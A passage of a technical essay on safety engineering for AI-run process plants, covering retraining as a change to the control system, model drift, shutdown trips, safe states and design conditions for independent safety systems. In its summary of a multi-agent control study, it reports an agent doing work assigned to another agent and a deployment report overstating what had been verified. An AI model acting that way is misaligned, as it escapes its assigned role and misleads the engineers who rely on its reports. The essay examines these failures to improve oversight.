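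The operating record also loses much of its value. If the company retrained the AI every month, each version would have at most a month of its own record, and a month without a loss of control rules out only rates above 36 a year, with 95% confidence. Successive versions are probably similar, so the records of earlier versions count for something, but nobody knows how much.

Replacing a conventional controller with an AI can change the control system's structure as well as its behaviour. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared conventional and reinforcement-learning versions of eight simulated systems, from cars to a wind turbine. They report that the AI versions had 25.7% more core functional blocks and 20.5% more connections on average, although the averages in their results give 21% and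 14%. The AI version of the chemical reactor had fewer of both, with 116 core blocks instead of 129 and 244 connections instead of 326. That doesn't necessarily make it easier to check, because one block can contain an entire neural network.

Freezing the model also creates a problem, because the plant keeps changing. ISO/IEC call the growing mismatch between model and plant "drift", and advise companies to plan for updates from the earliest stages of design. A company therefore has to choose between letting the model become outdated and rechecking it after each update.

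Ordinary change control could easily miss all of this, because retraining changes only the control system, which gets less formal review than the SIS. Yet it could raise the demand rate from 0.1 to 2 a year. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change, and that companies often skip their change procedures or apply them loosely. She proposes writing down the assumptions that make the design safe and watching for signs that they no longer hold. The process industries commonly use leaks as a warning sign, but leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades.

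For the reactor, the list might include fewer than 0.17 losses of pressure control a year, a pressure rise of no more than 2 bar a minute and no more than 300 kg of unreacted feed. No source sets out a change procedure for an AI controller in these terms, but a reasonable one would be:

1. Give every trained version its own identity, and keep the previous one ready to reinstall.
2. Run both versions through the same simulated disturbances and compare them on each assumption in the list.
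3. Let the new version only advise until operators have seen how it behaves.
4. If it breaks an assumption, repeat the hazard analysis and the trip calculation before giving it control.
5. Monitor the same assumptions between retrainings, because the plant can change even when the AI doesn't.

### One model for the control logic, the safety logic and the tests

If the control and safety teams use the same AI model to write their programs, the plant loses much of the benefit of having separate teams, without anybody deciding to give it up.

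In *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen propose having one AI agent handle most of a control system's life cycle. The agent interprets the requirements, writes and deploys the control program, arranges virtual commissioning, monitors the running system and keeps improving its own skills. The programs are conventional, so the agent doesn't move the equipment directly. In the demonstration, three coloured lights represented a conveyor motor, a sensor and a robot arm.

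A second paper by an overlapping group tested the idea on real equipment. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, used three agents to build and revise the program for a small sorting station with a conveyor, a camera and a robot. The agents had separate roles but ran in the same software instance and used the same language model. They produced a working system, and the researchers recorded several problems along the way:

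- The controller agent wrote the robot's motion code itself, although its instructions gave that work to the robot agent. It delegated the work only after a reminder.
- A deployment report claimed that the program would still detect sensor events while it was busy recognising an image. The check had established only that the program sent a stop command to the conveyor first. Whether an event could be missed also depended on how quickly the conveyor stopped.
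- The program waited for the robot in one version and carried on in another, and the records didn't explain the change.
- After a communication error, the controller agent suspected the wrong causes until somebody outside prompted it to inspect the data. It then found that its program read five bytes of a six-byte message.

These observations come from one workstation and don't include failure rates, and neither demonstration included an SIS. The first two observations still matter for safety engineering. Assigning separate roles to agents didn't keep their work separate, and the agents overstated what they had checked.

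Suppose a company used one model to write the reactor's control program, its trip and the tests of both. The data sheet gives pressures as absolute, measured from a vacuum, while the transmitters show gauge pressure, measured from the surrounding air. The two differ by about 1 bar, so the trip should act when the transmitter shows 13. The model fails to convert the pressure and sets the trip at 14. It also writes a test that simulates a reading of 14 and checks that the valves close. The test passes, but the trip acts 1 bar late and leaves 30 seconds instead of 60. A ten-year-old trip that needs 43 seconds would be too slow.

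*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, notes that a draft of the ISO/IEC report ranked AI used only to develop a safety function as less critical than AI that is part of the function. The article criticises this classification for ignoring the actual risk of the whole system. A good argument for the lower ranking is that engineers can read and test a conventional program whoever wrote it, but can't read a neural network in the same way. This argument fails if the engineers only glance at the program or ask the model that wrote it to review it.

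Egawa and Mariani list ways to make redundant AI systems more diverse: different teams, training data, problem formulations, labelling rules, hardware, sensors, self-checks and types of AI. The list concerns AI that runs in the plant, but much of it could apply to AI that writes programs. Using a second company's model would help less than it appears to if both models learned from similar text. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, even students who worked separately made the same mistakes. It would be safer to have a person who hasn't seen the model's work write the safety requirements and expected test results from the original documents.

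### When stopping is not safe

Engineers design the trip on the assumption that the plant has a safe state and can reach it. Egawa and Mariani describe a conventional backup for an AI that could be as simple as doing nothing, which they call a "fail-safe null action". The computer at the English reactor kept its outputs constant, and the reactor overheated because it needed more cooling. Engineers can rely on doing nothing only if they have checked that it is safe at every stage of the process.

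The example reactor still needs cooling and stirring after the feed stops. If the AI kept control of the cooling valve after a trip and had been trained to save energy, it might close the valve because nothing was being produced. The trip therefore has to take control of the cooling and stirrer away from the AI as well as shut the feed valves. It could do this for the cooling valve without a program, by cutting the valve's signal so that a spring opens it.

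Opening a cooling valve only helps if water is available. If the same AI ran the cooling-water pumps and the power supply for the whole site, one mistake could both make a shutdown necessary and cut off the cooling the reactor needs afterwards. An elevated tank that drains by gravity would avoid this dependence, but a tank sized for the original operating conditions would be far too small if the AI had let unreacted feed accumulate. With 300 kg of unreacted feed, the reaction still has 120 MJ of heat to release, which about 1.4 cubic metres of water could absorb by warming up 20°C. With 3,000 kg, the tank would need to hold 14 cubic metres.

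Restarting also adds risk, as the start-up accidents at Texas City and Institute showed. If one restart in twenty led to another loss of control, restarts would add 0.1 demands a year on the shutdown system of a reactor that tripped twice a year, as many as the original control system caused in total. An AI trained mostly on steady running may also perform worst during start-up, so operators should be able to restart the plant without it.

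Some processes can't be left unattended even after they are shut down. A nuclear reactor, for example, continues to produce heat after the chain reaction stops, so operators have to keep cooling it. Such a plant's safety system needs equipment with its own sensors and power that can control the process for hours or days without the AI, and operators need regular practice in using it.

### Design conditions for a plant run by AI

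No source lists all the conditions for keeping an independent shutdown system effective when an AI runs the plant. The conditions below follow from the five assumptions and apply in addition to the usual separation of sensors, logic, valves and network access.

| Assumption | Condition that protects it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Demands are rare | Design the trip for the demand rate the AI might cause. Count alarms and trips, and return to conventional control after two losses of pressure control in a year. | ISO/IEC recognise that AI can change the demand rate. CISA recommends performance thresholds. The figure of two is inference. |
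| Analysts foresaw the hazards | Restrict the AI to operating conditions that the hazard analysis covered, including a limit on unreacted feed. Allow random exploration only in a simulator. | Egawa and Mariani describe the restriction and ISO/IEC warn about exploration. The limit on unreacted feed is inference. |
| The controller stays as analysed | Allow no learning during operation. Treat each retraining as a change that could affect the trip, and check it against a written list of assumptions. | ISO/IEC for offline learning and Leveson for the list. Linking retraining to a review of the trip is inference. |
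| Different people and tools built the two systems | Have people write the safety requirements and expected test results without using the model that wrote the control program. Give no AI agent permission to change both systems. | Inference, supported by the problems that Liu and colleagues recorded. |
| Stopping makes the process safe | Define a safe state that doesn't depend on the AI. Let the trip take over cooling, stirring and anything else that must continue, and have an operator approve the restart. | Inference, supported by the English reactor accident. An operator reset after a trip is already normal practice. |
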